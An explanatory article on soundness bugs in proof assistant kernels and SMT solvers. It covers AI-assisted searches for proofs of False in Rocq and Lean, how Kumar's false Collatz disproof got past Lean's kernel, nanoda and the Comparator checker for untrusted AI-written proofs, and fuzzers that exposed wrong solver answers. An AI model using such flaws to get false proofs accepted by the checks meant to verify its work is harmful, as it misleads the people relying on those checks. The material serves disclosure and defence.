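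Stérin puts the earlier pace of discovery in Rocq at about one such bug a year. The developers' list has 56 bugs from about twenty years, or nearly three a year. The rates may differ because the list also includes critical bugs that don't directly give a proof of False, such as a buffer overflow on large records and memory corruption through unsafe tactics. The seven bugs found in three days would have taken about two and a half years to find at the list's rate, and seven years at Stérin's.

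It is less clear how much the model contributed. The experiment had no control arm, such as agents that got no hints, or experts who got the same hints and the same three days. The four people who found or helped find most of the bugs on Rocq's list did so alongside their other work, and nobody knows what they would have found if they had worked on nothing else for 72 hours. The average pace of discovery over twenty years is a poor substitute for that comparison, since in most weeks probably nobody was trying to prove False.

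### Seven bugs against none

The search wasn't designed to rank the kernels, so the table doesn't establish that Lean's is more reliable than Rocq's. Stérin's hints were more precise for Rocq than for Lean, so the agents had a better idea of where to look in Rocq. They probably also got more help from Rocq's list of past bugs, because Lean had nothing as systematic. The Rocq developers' unusual openness about bugs may therefore have made new ones easier to find.

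Stérin also had no formal rule for when to stop, so we can't tell how much longer it would have taken to find an eighth bug. The search used only one model, and another might have done better on Lean's C++ code or worse on Rocq's OCaml.

In March, the agents missed a soundness bug in the way Lean's kernel handles nested data types. The bug, which the next section describes, was found in July, but *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists all versions of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected, so it was already present when the agents searched.

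Finding no bugs can be weak evidence that a kernel has none. Suppose that a search has a 20% chance of finding any particular bug, independently of the others. If a kernel had five bugs, the search would miss all of them about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It would need about a 45% chance of finding each bug to reduce the chance of missing all five to 5%. The actual chance of finding each bug in Stérin's search is unknown, and it may well have been lower for Lean because the hints were vaguer.

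The search also missed bugs in Rocq. As far as anyone has reported, a human found the bug that left universe checking partly switched off after a module had closed. VulnCheck's *Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* credits it to Gaëtan Gilbert, one of the four people mentioned above, and lists all versions up to 9.2.0 as affected, so it was also present in March. Another bug in the termination check, credited to Yann Leray and described in VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*, was still open in 9.2.0.

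Rocq had at least seven soundness bugs that its developers didn't know about, nanoda had at least two, and lean4lean had at least one. These lower bounds hold regardless of the hints and the stopping rule, because each bug comes with a proof of False. Comparing the counts can't settle whether Lean's kernel is better built than Rocq's, because the differences between them depend on the hints and the stopping rule.

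### The Hulin bug and Lean's summer of fixes

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 solely to fix a soundness bug in the kernel. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The bug concerned free variables. To prove "if p then q", one usually says "let h be a proof of p" and then proves q using h. Here h is a free variable, a placeholder that makes sense only inside that argument. A finished proof must not contain free variables, because it would then rest on an assumption that its statement doesn't mention. Lean's kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, whose values Lean never unfolds in later proofs. The fix applies the rule to them too.

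Lean's developers play down the danger, with some reason. Only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already has "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted. The bug also did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from people or machines that may be dishonest. A mathematician writing ordinary proofs would never have run into it. It was still a flaw in the kernel, and it matters to anyone who builds a stranger's Lean project and relies on the kernel's approval alone.

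Lean (2026) released version 4.32.2 six days later, on 28 July, to fix the bug in nested data types. The notes for version 4.33.0, which Lean (2026) published on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel, including the two July fixes. The developers class five as fixes for soundness bugs and a sixth as a possible one. The other six add checks or deal with faults that aren't known to make the kernel unsound.

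Two of the new bugs are of familiar types. In one, a user could choose a name that clashed with one the kernel generates internally, the same kind of mistake as the clash over `α` in Rocq's native evaluator. In the other, the kernel could fail to detect that a universe level might be the level of propositions, which follow different rules from data. This bug affected comparator users too, unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

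That makes five soundness bugs fixed in under three weeks, in a kernel where such reports had been rare. Language models helped find at least two of them. Hulin used one, and Ramana Kumar, who found the bug in nested types, also had help from AI. But the figure doesn't show what the models could do unaided. Once the bug in nested types was public, Lean's developers had good reason to check the kernel carefully, and OpenAI helped them with an audit. A careful audit after a bug like that tends to find more, whether people or models do it.

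### Are language models speeding up discovery?

Kumar's false proof exploited both the Lean bug in nested types and an unrelated bug in nanoda, according to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed only a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the language model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. Brossard quotes Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying "This is going to keep happening" and reports his view that AIs are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels.

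Others expect the same. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, offers a wager on AI-generated Lean proofs that exploit soundness bugs. The terms require someone to publish such a proof within a year and at least two experienced Lean programmers to spend time on it, for example because it claims to resolve something significant.

Models have also found faults outside the kernels. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed a short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the fault was in a low-level function for extracting substrings, not in the kernel. All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the fault. The company found it while testing new code-review instructions for GPT-5.6.

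Five Rocq bugs got public vulnerability records in August, but they were not all new, and language models may not have found them all. Stérin's two had been fixed since March. The other three are credited to Leray, Gilbert and, according to VulnCheck, Jason Gross, with no mention of AI. Brossard shares the credit for at least four of the five and also requested a vulnerability number for the Lean bug that month. The timing may therefore reflect one person's interest in getting these bugs into the public catalogues more than the rate at which anyone was finding them.

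The evidence also covers only two families of tools. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable search of Isabelle, HOL Light or Agda. HOL Light would be an especially useful target because its kernel is so small and people have already checked it with great care. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer, says that it "has survived particularly intense audits", and gives an example of a language model translating textbook proofs into HOL Light. If a team of agents spent 72 hours on HOL Light with hints as good as those for Rocq and found nothing, this would be much better evidence for small kernels than the bug lists are, and finding a proof of False would be even more informative.

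Repeating the Rocq search on each new release with the same model and hints would also help. If the models are mostly finding old bugs, such as the one that may date back to the first termination check, each search should find fewer than the last. If the number doesn't fall, either there are far more old bugs than expected or the developers are adding bugs about as fast as they fix them.

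## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean

The bug in nested data types, which Stérin's agents missed in March, became public in July through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and multiplied by 3 and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Paulson writes on Machine Logic that the problem has attracted "serious mathematicians and cranks alike" for nearly a century. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, who had earlier helped to build the verified proof checker Candle, published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false.

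### From publication to repair

Kumar produced the proof with the help of AI, and it was complete by the usual tests. Lean's kernel accepted it, its list of axioms was empty, and it contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It also passed a recent version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a fault in the kernel, reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. According to the developers' post-mortem, quoted by skybrian, the fix came one hour after the report. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. The release notes credit Kumar with discovering the bug and Gopinathan with reporting it.

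The conjecture's fame probably helped people notice the bug, since a disproof of it invites scrutiny. A false lemma about a file format might have gone unnoticed for years. The developers took an hour to fix the bug, which had probably been in the kernel for nearly three years. Brossard lists even the earliest versions of Lean 4 as affected, and the first stable version dates from September 2023.

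Lean's developers also responded quickly, though less so, to the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. According to Trail of Bits, a developer proposed a fix for the memory fault about 90 minutes after the report, and the team merged it after about three hours. It took five days to remove the underlying mismatch, in which Lean's definition of a substring function and its compiled code gave different results for enormous positions. That proof was easier to expose than Kumar's because it relied on compiled code, which added an extra axiom to its list of assumptions. These times measure how fast Lean's developers respond to a report, not how often such bugs occur or how many false proofs nobody has reported.

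Brossard's security advisory of 2 August rates the bug's severity at 7.1 out of 10, or "high". It also notes that Lean had no security policy and had not enabled private vulnerability reporting. The advisory is wrong to say that no stable release contained the fix, since version 4.32.2 had been out for five days. The bug later received the number CVE-2026-72844.

Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their proofs with a repaired kernel. Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares proof checkers for Lean, has in effect done this for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, by running each checker on a copy of it. In late November, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel accepted the whole library in about 34 minutes of processor time. So no theorem in that copy depends on the bugs that the developers had fixed by that version.

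### How an unused argument escaped checking

In Lean, an inductive type is a data type defined by listing its constructors. The natural numbers have two constructors, one for zero and one that takes a number and gives the next. The kernel checks each inductive definition and derives an induction rule from it. For the natural numbers, the rule is that a statement holds for every number if it holds for zero and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n.

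An inductive type is nested if it refers to itself inside another inductive type. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, gives the example of a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

To derive an induction rule for trees, the kernel must also handle the trees inside the lists. It therefore creates an auxiliary type, here called `ListTree`, which is a copy of `List` with `Tree` as the element type. A `ListTree` is either empty or a tree followed by another `ListTree`. The kernel then checks `Tree` and `ListTree` together, as two types that refer to each other.

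`List` has one parameter, the type of its elements, and its constructors mention it. But a type can also have a parameter that its constructors never mention, called a phantom parameter. Programmers use these as labels, for example to keep lengths in metres apart from lengths in feet. Suppose that the type `Parcel A n` has a single constructor, which takes a value of type A, and that n is only a label. The fault then worked like this:

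1. Someone defines a type E with a constructor that takes a `Parcel E n`, and puts some expression in the place of n.
2. The kernel creates an auxiliary type for `Parcel E n` by copying the constructor of `Parcel` and filling in E for A. The constructor doesn't mention n, so the expression does not appear in the copy.
3. The kernel checks the auxiliary type and finds nothing wrong with it.
4. The kernel accepts the definition of E, which still contains the unchecked expression.

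The expression could therefore be nonsense. Kumar's proof used a malformed projection. A projection reads one field from a record and names the type of record it expects, but the one in the proof read from a value of an unrelated type. This is dangerous because a type of record can have a field for a proof of False. Nobody can make such a record, because nobody can fill in the field. But if a projection could read that field from a different record that anyone can make, the result would count as a proof of False.

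Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because the frontend, which translates what users type into the kernel's language, checks the arguments and would have reported an error. Only a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel could avoid that check. Rapid7 gives the examples of building a malicious project or importing a malicious package, either of which runs its author's metaprograms.

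The fix makes the kernel check these arguments too. The post-mortem correctly calls the fault an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's logic, because the logic never allowed the malformed expression. The kernel could also do without the part that contained the bug. If the frontend turned nested types into groups of ordinary ones, the kernel would never have to handle a nested type and could not have had this bug. In 2024 Breitner was under the impression that Lean worked this way.

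### The other bug, in nanoda

Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust independently of the official kernel, did check the unused argument. But it did not check that the record type named in a projection matched the type of the value, so it accepted the malformed projection in Kumar's proof.

Rapid7's version of the CVE record attributes this second omission to the official kernel as well. The developers' account is more convincing, because their fix only added a type check for the arguments that the kernel had been dropping, and that was enough to make the kernel reject the proof. The kernel did have a related weakness, which the developers fixed in August as a precaution: it ignored the names when comparing two projections.

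A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from the kernel's. The proof could exploit this bug in both, and a different bug in the remaining checker.

Brossard concluded that rechecking a proof independently "was not sufficient" against this flaw. The developers concluded instead that independent checking still works, since the proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. Which of them is right depends on the version of nanoda used. Its bug was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report, and so some days before Kumar published the proof. An up-to-date copy would therefore have rejected the proof on the first day, while a slightly older one would have accepted it.

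The proof was built around an expression that the old nanoda accepted, so the match between the two bugs was no accident. The previous section gave three possible explanations for why the bugs became known within about a week of each other: chance, a model that had read Jeremy Chen's report of the nanoda bug, and new models strong enough to find the Lean bug. An older model failed to find the Lean bug in March, which fits the third explanation but doesn't rule out that Kumar's model had read Chen's report.

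How the model got the nanoda bug matters to people who rely on two checkers. If it took the bug from a public report, updating the checkers promptly is a good defence against proofs like this one. If it found both bugs by itself, someone with a similar model may be able to find a new pair in the current versions.

### How Comparator works

Lean's developers built Comparator to support a series of competitions, known as AIMO, in which language models write Lean proofs. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The other party sends a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then goes through these steps:

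1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can change on the computer.
2. It exports the results to a data format that other programs can read.
3. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition that the statement uses, is the same in both exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the challenge permits.
5. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel, outside the sandbox.
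6. If the user has asked for it, it also runs the solution through nanoda.

Comparing definitions prevents a solver from proving something easier under the same name. The export keeps the solver's metaprograms out of the process where the kernel does the final check. Hulin's bug therefore didn't affect Comparator users (Lean, 2026).

This separation did not stop Kumar's proof, because the exported data included the malformed definition and the kernel that rechecked it lacked the same check. Comparator's documentation lists a correct kernel as one of its assumptions. If the user turns on nanoda, only one of "the Lean or the nanoda kernel" has to be correct, but the sample configuration has nanoda turned off. In late July, even users who had turned it on needed a copy with the latest fix.

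Comparator also can't check whether a challenge is well posed. In an example from its documentation, the solver must fill in a definition and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The challenge's author wants the answer "true" or "false", but the solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. A person has to review the answers to such challenges.

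The current Lean manual advises anyone checking a possibly malicious proof to run Comparator with several kernels. It classifies AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious. Lean now ships with five kernels, including nanoda and lean4lean.

### The audit

The developers then looked for similar faults in the rest of the kernel. For most of the twelve kernel changes in version 4.33.0, Lean (2026) states whether each one fixed a soundness bug and whether the bug affected Comparator users. In this table, "got past Comparator" means Comparator would have missed the bug when it used only the official kernel.

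| Change to the kernel | Soundness bug? | Got past Comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks unused arguments in nested types (Kumar's bug) | Yes | Yes |
| Recognises universe levels that may turn out to be the level of propositions | Yes | Yes |
| Rejects free variables in opaque declarations (Hulin's bug) | Yes | No |
| Rejects names that could clash with the kernel's own names for nested types | Yes | No |
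| Corrects a fault in the module system | Yes | No |
| Adds further checks for free variables | Possibly | No |
| Checks universe levels in recursive definitions marked "partial" or "unsafe" | Not known to be | – |
| Simplifies universe levels in more places | No | – |
| Four changes that add checks as a precaution | Not known to be | – |

The bugs in the top two rows are the most serious, because a careful user who ran Comparator with its sample settings could still have accepted a false proof. Kumar's bug, the name clash and one of the four precautionary changes all concerned nested types.

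Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to look for bugs the audit had missed, and reported three more ways to prove False. All three still worked in version 4.33.0, and version 4.33.1 fixed them on 21 August (Lean, 2026).

One bug involved how the kernel stores the results of equality checks. While checking a proof, the kernel often has to decide by computation whether two expressions are equal, and it stores the pairs it finds equal. Its test never equates different expressions, but it can miss an equality. The store grouped equal expressions together, so once the kernel had found that a equals b and b equals c, it would also treat a and c as equal, even though the test alone might not have found this. That answer was correct, but it now depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made. Selsam's models found an input for which the kernel built an induction rule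 whose parts did not fit together, and this gave a proof of False. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that an affected kernel builds the same faulty rule again from exported data, so Comparator would have missed this bug with the official kernel alone, but Nanoda caught it.

The next bug concerned propositions. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone read data out of a proof. Otherwise two proofs that count as equal could contain different data, say "true" and "false", which would then be equal too. The kernel enforces this by testing whether something is a proposition. When the test got stuck halfway through a computation, it returned "no" where the kernel should have rejected the expression, so the ban on reading data no longer applied. The developers report that nanoda also accepted the false proof, although they believe that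 lean4lean does not have the bug. For users who check proofs with both the official kernel and nanoda, this is worse than Kumar's case, because the same trick worked on both checkers. Kumar's proof had to exploit a different bug in each, one of them already fixed.

The last of the three was in Lean's memory management. Lean counts the references to each object so that it can free objects no longer in use. The counter had 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could overflow it, corrupt the kernel's memory and obtain a proof of False. This did not affect nanoda, which does not use Lean's runtime system.

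Lean (2026) also describes these three bugs in the notes for version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, and adds that all of them need a deliberately constructed input. Including the five in version 4.33.0, the developers fixed eight soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August, a month of unusually intensive searching.

Version 4.33.1 also addressed two weaknesses that nobody is known to have used to prove False. It requires version 6.3.0 or later of the arithmetic library GMP, because older versions have bugs that can make Lean's results wrong in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2 until then. The other change completes the repair of nested types. After the July fix, the kernel checked that an unused argument made sense, but not that it was the argument the definition allowed in that place. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* has an example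 where the argument is a fixed value instead of the type's own parameter.

Lean Kernel Arena now includes Kumar's bug as a standing test, described in *Test "nested-unused-param"*. In late November the suite had 97 invalid proofs, and current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all of them. Of the 36 checkers on the site, only metalean-fast still accepted the proof based on Kumar's bug. The tests can show that an old bug has not come back, but a checker that passes all 97 can still have an undiscovered bug.

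## How fuzzing exposed wrong answers in SMT solvers

SMT solvers are harder to test for soundness bugs than proof assistant kernels. A kernel should never accept a proof of False, so testers know to look for one. But the right answer from an SMT solver is "sat" for some formulas and "unsat" for others, so a tester who has only a formula and the solver's answer can't tell whether the answer is wrong.

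Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Random formulas are easy to generate, but working out the right answers is the task that solvers exist to do. A fuzzer therefore needs a test oracle, a way to tell when an answer is wrong. Crashes can be detected without one, and the early fuzzers were mainly good at finding crashes. In 2009 Robert Brummayer and Armin Biere built FuzzSMT, which generates formulas from scratch by following a grammar. It covered arrays and bit-vectors, which are fixed-length sequences of bits that represent machine numbers. As Mansur and colleagues point out, FuzzSMT could reveal a wrong answer only if the tester ran several solvers and got different answers. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) reports that FuzzSMT found 16 defects in five solvers,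 none of them in Z3.

Ten years later, Z3 and CVC4 had a good reputation. Users had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 since April 2015 and fewer than 50 in CVC4 since July 2010. Nearly all were found when a program that used the solver went wrong, rather than through testing. Then, between 2019 and 2021, two groups of researchers built fuzzers that were better at generating formulas and judging the answers, and found hundreds more.

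### Comparing two solvers

The simplest oracle is a second solver. As with proof kernels, when two solvers give opposite answers, one of them is wrong. Winterer and colleagues used this idea in their fuzzer OpFuzz. In one case, OpFuzz took the true statement that for every integer a there is an integer b such that 2b differs from a, and replaced "differs from" with "equals". The new formula means that every integer is even, which is false, so the right answer is "unsat". CVC4 answered "unsat", but Z3 answered "sat".

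*Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) explains how to tell which of two disagreeing solvers is wrong if the one that answered "sat" has supplied a model. If the model's values make the formula true, the other solver's "unsat" is wrong. If they don't, the "sat" is probably wrong.

OpFuzz doesn't write formulas from scratch. It changes existing ones, called seeds, in the following steps:

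1. Take a formula from the collection of seeds.
2. Pick one of its operators at random.
3. Replace it with another operator of a compatible type, meaning one that accepts the same arguments and returns the same kind of result.
4. Run both solvers on the new formula.
5. Save the formula if either solver crashes or reports an error, or if their answers differ.
6. Return to step 2 with the new formula. After 200 to 400 changes, move on to another seed.

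The condition in step 3 keeps the formulas meaningful. "Greater than" can become "equals" or "at most", because all three compare numbers and return true or false, but it can't become "times", which returns a number. A solver would reject such a formula while reading it, so the test would never reach the code that does the reasoning.

Two swaps were enough to expose another bug in Z3:

- Seed: 2a/a > a·a > 1
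- After the first swap: 2a/a = a·a = 1
- After the second swap: 2a/a = a/a = 1

If a is not 0, the first fraction is 2 and the formula is false. But SMT-LIB, the standard language for such formulas, lets a solver choose any value for a division by zero, as long as it chooses the same value each time. When a is 0, both fractions are 0/0, and choosing 1 for 0/0 makes the formula true, so Z3's answer of "unsat" was wrong.

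### A year of OpFuzz

OpFuzz is only 212 lines of Python. From September 2019 to September 2020, Winterer and colleagues ran it on Z3 and CVC4 with about 319,000 seed formulas, most of them from the benchmark collection used in the solvers' annual competition. One bug can cause OpFuzz to save many formulas, so they reported one wrong answer per theory at a time, waited for the fix, and then checked whether the remaining formulas still triggered bugs. They also shrank each formula before reporting it, to an average of 426 bytes.

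The researchers reported 1,092 bugs. The solvers' developers confirmed 819 of these as separate bugs and had fixed 685 by the time of the paper. The developers marked 106 reports as duplicates and rejected 122, mostly because the solver had been set up incorrectly.

| | Z3 | CVC4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 811 | 281 | 1,092 |
| Confirmed | 578 | 241 | 819 |
| Confirmed, by type: | | | |
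| Crashes | 316 | 185 | 501 |
| Soundness bugs | 157 | 27 | 184 |
| Invalid models | 83 | 19 | 102 |
| Other | 22 | 10 | 32 |

A solver produces an invalid model when it correctly returns "sat" but gives values that don't satisfy the formula. For example, CVC4 returned −3/2 and −1/2 for a formula that required two numbers whose product is 1, but the product of those values is 3/4.

In one year, a short script found more soundness bugs in Z3 than all of Z3's users had reported in the previous four years. Most of the bugs did not depend on unusual settings. Of the 819 confirmed bugs, 489 were in the solvers' default modes, as were 125 of the 184 soundness bugs.

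The soundness bugs were unevenly spread over the theories, the kinds of data that a formula can mention:

| Theory | Z3 | CVC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strings | 56 | 5 |
| Nonlinear arithmetic, real numbers | 32 | 4 |
| Nonlinear arithmetic, integers | 18 | 3 |
| Linear arithmetic | 14 | 4 |
| Bit-vectors | 10 | 1 |
| Sets | 1 | 3 |
| Other and mixed | 26 | 7 |

Z3 did worst on strings and on nonlinear arithmetic, where formulas multiply or divide variables by each other. This is probably because string solvers are comparatively new and nonlinear formulas are much harder to solve. Formulas with nonlinear real arithmetic made up about 5% of the seeds but produced 20% of Z3's soundness bugs, so the amount of testing doesn't explain the pattern.

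The table is less informative about theories with few bugs. About a quarter of the seeds involved floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals that computers use. These seeds led to only one soundness bug in Z3. But OpFuzz could swap only basic logical and arithmetic operators, none specific to floating-point numbers, so it could change how the parts of a floating-point formula were combined but not the floating-point calculations themselves.

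### Small mistakes in simplification

Many of the faults were in rewriters, the parts of a solver that simplify a formula before solving begins. A rewriter contains many rules for replacing one expression with another, and a single incorrect rule can produce a wrong answer.

XNOR, the opposite of XOR, returns 1 if two bits are equal and 0 if they differ. One of Z3's rules computed it by negating XOR, which works for two inputs but not for three. With three inputs, XNOR combines the first two and then combines the result with the third. If all three are 1, the correct result is 1, but negating XOR gives 0. Z3's result was wrong for every combination of three bits. Z3 answered "unsat" to a formula stating that three-input XNOR equals the same calculation done in two steps, which is always true.

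CVC4 mishandled square roots. It replaced "the square root of x" with "a number y such that y·y = x". No real number fits when x is negative, so CVC4 wrongly concluded that the formula had no solution. SMT-LIB allows the square root of a negative number to take any value, as it does for division by zero.

Another bug in Z3 was in the rule for "all of these are different", where the code skipped the last item in the list. Z3 therefore returned "sat" for a formula that required three truth values to be all different, although only two exist. The developer fixed the bug by deleting two characters.

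Winterer and colleagues examined all the fixes of up to ten lines and found that most dealt with subtle special cases like these. Some bugs needed larger fixes. For one soundness bug in CVC4, the developers replaced part of the code that rewrites "for all" and "there exists", changing 588 lines.

### Why ordinary tests missed them

Developers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run. OpFuzz hardly raised coverage, which suggests that the bugs it found were in code that tests already reached. Winterer and colleagues took 1,000 seeds and made 300 changes to each. The seeds alone ran 33.2% of the lines in Z3, and adding the changed formulas raised this to 33.5%. In CVC4, coverage rose from 28.5% to 28.8%.

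So the bugs were mostly in code that the seeds already ran, but that went wrong only on particular inputs. For example, a test of the XNOR rule with two inputs runs the faulty line and gets the right answer. The researchers also point out that solvers are highly recursive, so the same functions run repeatedly with different arguments. They compared the solvers' step-by-step logs and found that these differed more from the seed's log with each swap, even though nearly the same lines of code ran. A developer who relied on coverage would have seen almost no difference between the seeds, which very rarely exposed a bug, and the changed formulas, which exposed hundreds.

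### Formulas with a known answer

A tester can do without a second solver by building formulas whose answer is known in advance. Mansur and colleagues did this with their fuzzer STORM, which produces only satisfiable formulas. It works in three phases:

1. Choose a value for every variable in a seed. Break the seed into its parts and record whether each part is true or false under those values.
2. Combine the parts into new formulas using only "and" and "not", which are enough to express every logical combination. Work out the truth of each new formula from the truth of its parts.
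3. Pick some of these formulas at random. State the true ones as they are and the negations of the false ones.

The chosen values satisfy the final formula, so a solver that answers "unsat" is wrong. This error is more dangerous than a wrong "sat".

Here is how this works for one of the bugs in Z3, in a simplified version. Let A be true and B false. Then "B" is false, and so is "not A, and B". STORM negates these two and keeps A:

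- not B
- not (not A, and B)
- A

The values chosen at the start satisfy all three lines, but one of Z3's optional simplification procedures returned "unsat". The equivalent shorter formula "not B, and A" did not trigger the bug, so a tester who simplified the formula first would have missed it.

STORM takes the values in the first phase from Z3 itself. The method still works if Z3 supplies a wrong model for the seed, because any values will do as long as STORM evaluates the parts correctly.

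Mansur and colleagues tested seven solvers and found 29 bugs that made a solver answer "unsat" to a satisfiable formula. They found 23 in Z3, four in Yices2, two in MathSAT5, and none in CVC4 or the other three solvers. The Z3 count includes bugs in its optional string solver and in some unreleased code. The Yices2 developers had missed the four bugs in their solver even though they were already running FuzzSMT continuously and comparing their solver's answers with those of others.

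STORM's formulas also looked realistic. The developer of the faulty simplification procedure asked which application the formula had come from, and suspected it was a tool from his own PhD work.

The researchers also tested STORM on 21 known bugs of the same dangerous kind, all reported and fixed between mid-November 2019 and mid-February 2020. STORM found six of them, and the researchers conclude that running it earlier would have prevented about a third of such reports. But the OpFuzz campaign was under way during those months, so some of the 21 reports may have come from that rival fuzzer rather than from users. STORM also missed 15 of the bugs, so a solver in which it finds nothing may still have bugs of this kind.

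### Fusing two formulas

STORM can't detect a wrong "sat", because "sat" is always the right answer to its formulas. Semantic fusion, which Winterer, Zhang and Su developed in 2019 and built into a tool called YinYang, can test for both wrong "sat" and wrong "unsat" answers. It combines two formulas that have the same known answer into a single formula that also has that answer.

Winterer illustrates this with two satisfiable formulas:

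- x > 0 and x > 1
- y < 0 and y < 1

YinYang introduces a new variable z, which stands for x + y. It follows that x = z − y and y = z − x. YinYang joins the formulas with "and", then replaces some of the x's with z − y and some of the y's with z − x:

- x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

Solutions of the two original formulas still satisfy the fused one. For instance, x = 2 solves the first and y = −1 the second. With z = 2 + (−1) = 1, the fused formula becomes 2 > 0, 2 > 1, −1 < 0 and −1 < 1, which are all true. But the solver can no longer treat the two halves separately, because z appears in both.

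Unsatisfiable formulas need more care. Start with "x > 0 and x < 0" and "y differs from y", neither of which can be true. If YinYang joined them with "and" and made the same kind of replacement, it could get this:

- x > 0 and z − y < 0 and z − x differs from y

This formula has a solution, x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, because it doesn't require z to equal x + y, so z − y need not equal x. YinYang therefore adds the condition z = x + y, which makes z − y < 0 equivalent to x < 0 and restores the contradiction. It also joins unsatisfiable formulas with "or" instead of "and", so that the solver has to refute both. With "and", it could stop after refuting one.

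Over about four months in 2019, the researchers ran roughly 800 million fused formulas through Z3 and CVC4. The developers confirmed 62 bugs, including 39 soundness bugs (34 in Z3 and five in CVC4). In their later paper on OpFuzz, the researchers credit YinYang with only 30 soundness bugs. To test whether fusion was needed, they took the seeds behind 50 of the reported bugs and joined them with "and" or "or", without the new variable. This triggered only five of the bugs again.

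### TypeFuzz and the older bugs in CVC4

OpFuzz can swap operators but can't add any, so each seed leads to a limited number of formulas. By 2021 the existing fuzzers were also finding fewer serious bugs, because developers had fixed so many. *Generative Type-Aware Mutation for Testing SMT Solvers* (Park, Winterer and colleagues, 2021) tried to overcome these limits with TypeFuzz. It replaces an expression in a seed with a new one of the same type, made from an operator in the SMT-LIB standard and other pieces of the seed, so the formula can grow with every change. Like OpFuzz, TypeFuzz then compares two solvers' answers.

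One seed formula joined a string x to itself, converted the result to a number, and required the negative of that number to be greater than 0. TypeFuzz replaced one x with an expression for the string "0". A string of digits never converts to a negative number, but SMT-LIB assigns −1 to a string that isn't a number, such as "0a". The negative of −1 is 1, so the new formula is satisfiable. CVC4 answered correctly, while Z3 wrongly answered "unsat". OpFuzz could not have produced this formula from the same seed, because the formula contains an extra operator.

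Between late January and mid-September 2021, Park and colleagues reported 237 bugs. The developers confirmed 189, including 73 soundness bugs, 49 in Z3 and 24 in CVC4. Eighteen of the CVC4 soundness bugs were in its default mode, where OpFuzz had found 11 in a year. Seven of those 18 were at least two years old, so they predated all the recent fuzzing campaigns. One had been in CVC4 since at least version 1.5, released in July 2017. It made the solver wrongly answer "unsat" to a short string formula that is true when its only number is set to 0. Several groups had been fuzzing string solvers since March 2019, some of them exclusively, and all had missed it.

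### What the counts mean

This table covers the four newer fuzzers. The figures for STORM include only wrong "unsat" answers.

| Fuzzer | Test oracle | Soundness bugs in Z3 | Soundness bugs in CVC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang | Fused formulas with a known answer | 34 | 5 |
| STORM | Formulas known to be satisfiable | 23 | 0 |
| OpFuzz | Two solvers disagree | 157 | 27 |
| TypeFuzz | Two solvers disagree | 49 | 24 |

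In the other rows, "soundness bug" means either a wrong "sat" or a wrong "unsat". Winterer and colleagues don't say how many of their 184 soundness bugs produced a wrong "unsat", the more dangerous kind. Six of the eight bugs they describe in detail did, but they didn't choose those eight at random.

Winterer notes that the same soundness bug can often produce both wrong "sat" and wrong "unsat" answers. In the XNOR bug, for example, Z3 treated two expressions that are always equal as if they were always different. This mistake leads to a wrong "unsat" if a formula requires the expressions to be equal, and a wrong "sat" if it requires them to differ. A bug that a tester first notices as a harmless false alarm may therefore be dangerous in another formula.

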